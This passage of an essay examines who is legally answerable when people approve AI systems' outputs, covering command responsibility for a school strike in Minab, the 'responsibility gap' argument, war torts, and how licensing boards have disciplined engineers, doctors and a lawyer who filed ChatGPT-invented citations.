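Commanders can be guilty of war crimes that their subordinates commit. Under the Rome Statute, a military commander must have had effective control over the forces, must have known or had reason to know of the crimes, and must have failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. (Just Security describes a stricter test, conscious disregard of clear information, but the statute applies that one to civilian superiors.)

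Command responsibility is of limited use when the approving officer made an honest mistake. If the officer lacked the intent required for a war crime, there was no war crime for the commander to prevent, since software can't commit one either. The commander might still be guilty of another offence, such as dereliction of duty for setting a pace that made verification impossible.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias called this kind of problem a "responsibility gap" in 2004. Three years later, Robert Sparrow applied the idea to autonomous weapons, arguing that it would be unfair to blame a programmer who had disclosed the weapon's limits, or a commander who could not predict what it would do, and that punishing the machine would be meaningless. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be unethical, because a just war requires someone to answer for deaths.

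Requiring a person to approve each target narrows the gap in responsibility but may not close it. The approving officer may trust the analyst, who trusts the database, whose managers expect officers to check for recent changes. An official quoted by Egypt Independent said the failures behind the Minab strike went back years and involved several layers. Each person might have made only a small mistake.

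The main reply is that people and states remain answerable whatever technology they use. Governments at the UN talks on autonomous weapons agreed in 2019 that accountability cannot pass to machines. Bo points out that planners choose which data a targeting system uses and can have it flag old records, so if they don't, that is a human failure investigators can trace. A state is also responsible for what its armed forces do, and owes compensation for their violations even if no individual is guilty of a crime.

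I find this reply convincing about who has a duty, but less so about whether anyone will enforce it. Families in Minab have no easy way to sue the United States, and the Pentagon controls most of the evidence. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that members of Congress were asking for the findings in July. Human Rights Watch (2026) says the attack "cannot be boiled down to a blameless mistake", which could be true even if no individual is guilty of a war crime. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed "war torts", under which a state would pay for certain harms from autonomous weapons without proof of a crime. Such payments would help the victims but would not identify or punish an officer who had ignored a warning.

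### What licensing boards can do

Medical and engineering boards can act where a criminal court can't, because they don't have to prove intent and can discipline someone before anyone is hurt. A board can issue a reprimand, require training or supervision, and suspend or revoke a licence. Losing a licence may harm a doctor more than a civil judgment that insurance pays.

Licensing boards do not appear to have published decisions that punish a doctor or engineer solely for approving an AI system's output without examining it, but older cases suggest how they might approach one. In 1981 two suspended walkways collapsed in a Kansas City hotel, killing 114 people. A steel fabricator had replaced each long supporting rod with two shorter ones, which doubled the load on a connection. The engineering firm approved the fabricator's drawings without noticing the danger. Prosecutors brought no charges,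 but Missouri revoked the licences of two engineers, including the one who had sealed the structural drawings and left the checking to others. A board would probably give little weight to the same defence from an engineer who sealed a dangerous design from an AI system.

*Murphy v. Board of Medical Examiners* (1997) is an important case for doctors who review insurance claims. An insurer's medical director in Arizona had refused to authorise gallbladder surgery that two other doctors considered necessary. The court held that this was a medical decision, which the state medical board could review, and rejected the insurer's argument that it was a coverage decision outside the board's power. Arizona's board could use the same power against a doctor who signed hundreds of software-generated refusals without reading the files, although courts in other states might disagree.

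A board can also take account of poor working conditions. In Britain, Dr Hadiza Bawa-Garba was convicted of manslaughter after a six-year-old patient died in 2011. The hospital was short of staff that day, and a computer failure had delayed test results. A tribunal suspended her, and the medical regulator then had her struck off. In 2018 the Court of Appeal restored the suspension and accepted that the tribunal could consider the hospital's failings. A doctor with a quota of 15 files an hour could make a similar argument.

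Lawyers have already been suspended for failing to check AI work. In 2023 Colorado suspended Zachariah Crabill for a year and a day, 90 days of it to be served, for filing a motion that cited cases ChatGPT had invented and then misleading the judge about it. Anyone can check in minutes whether a cited case exists. But a medical board would need the insurer's access logs to establish that a doctor never opened a patient's file, and most patients who are refused coverage have no reason to suspect this and complain.
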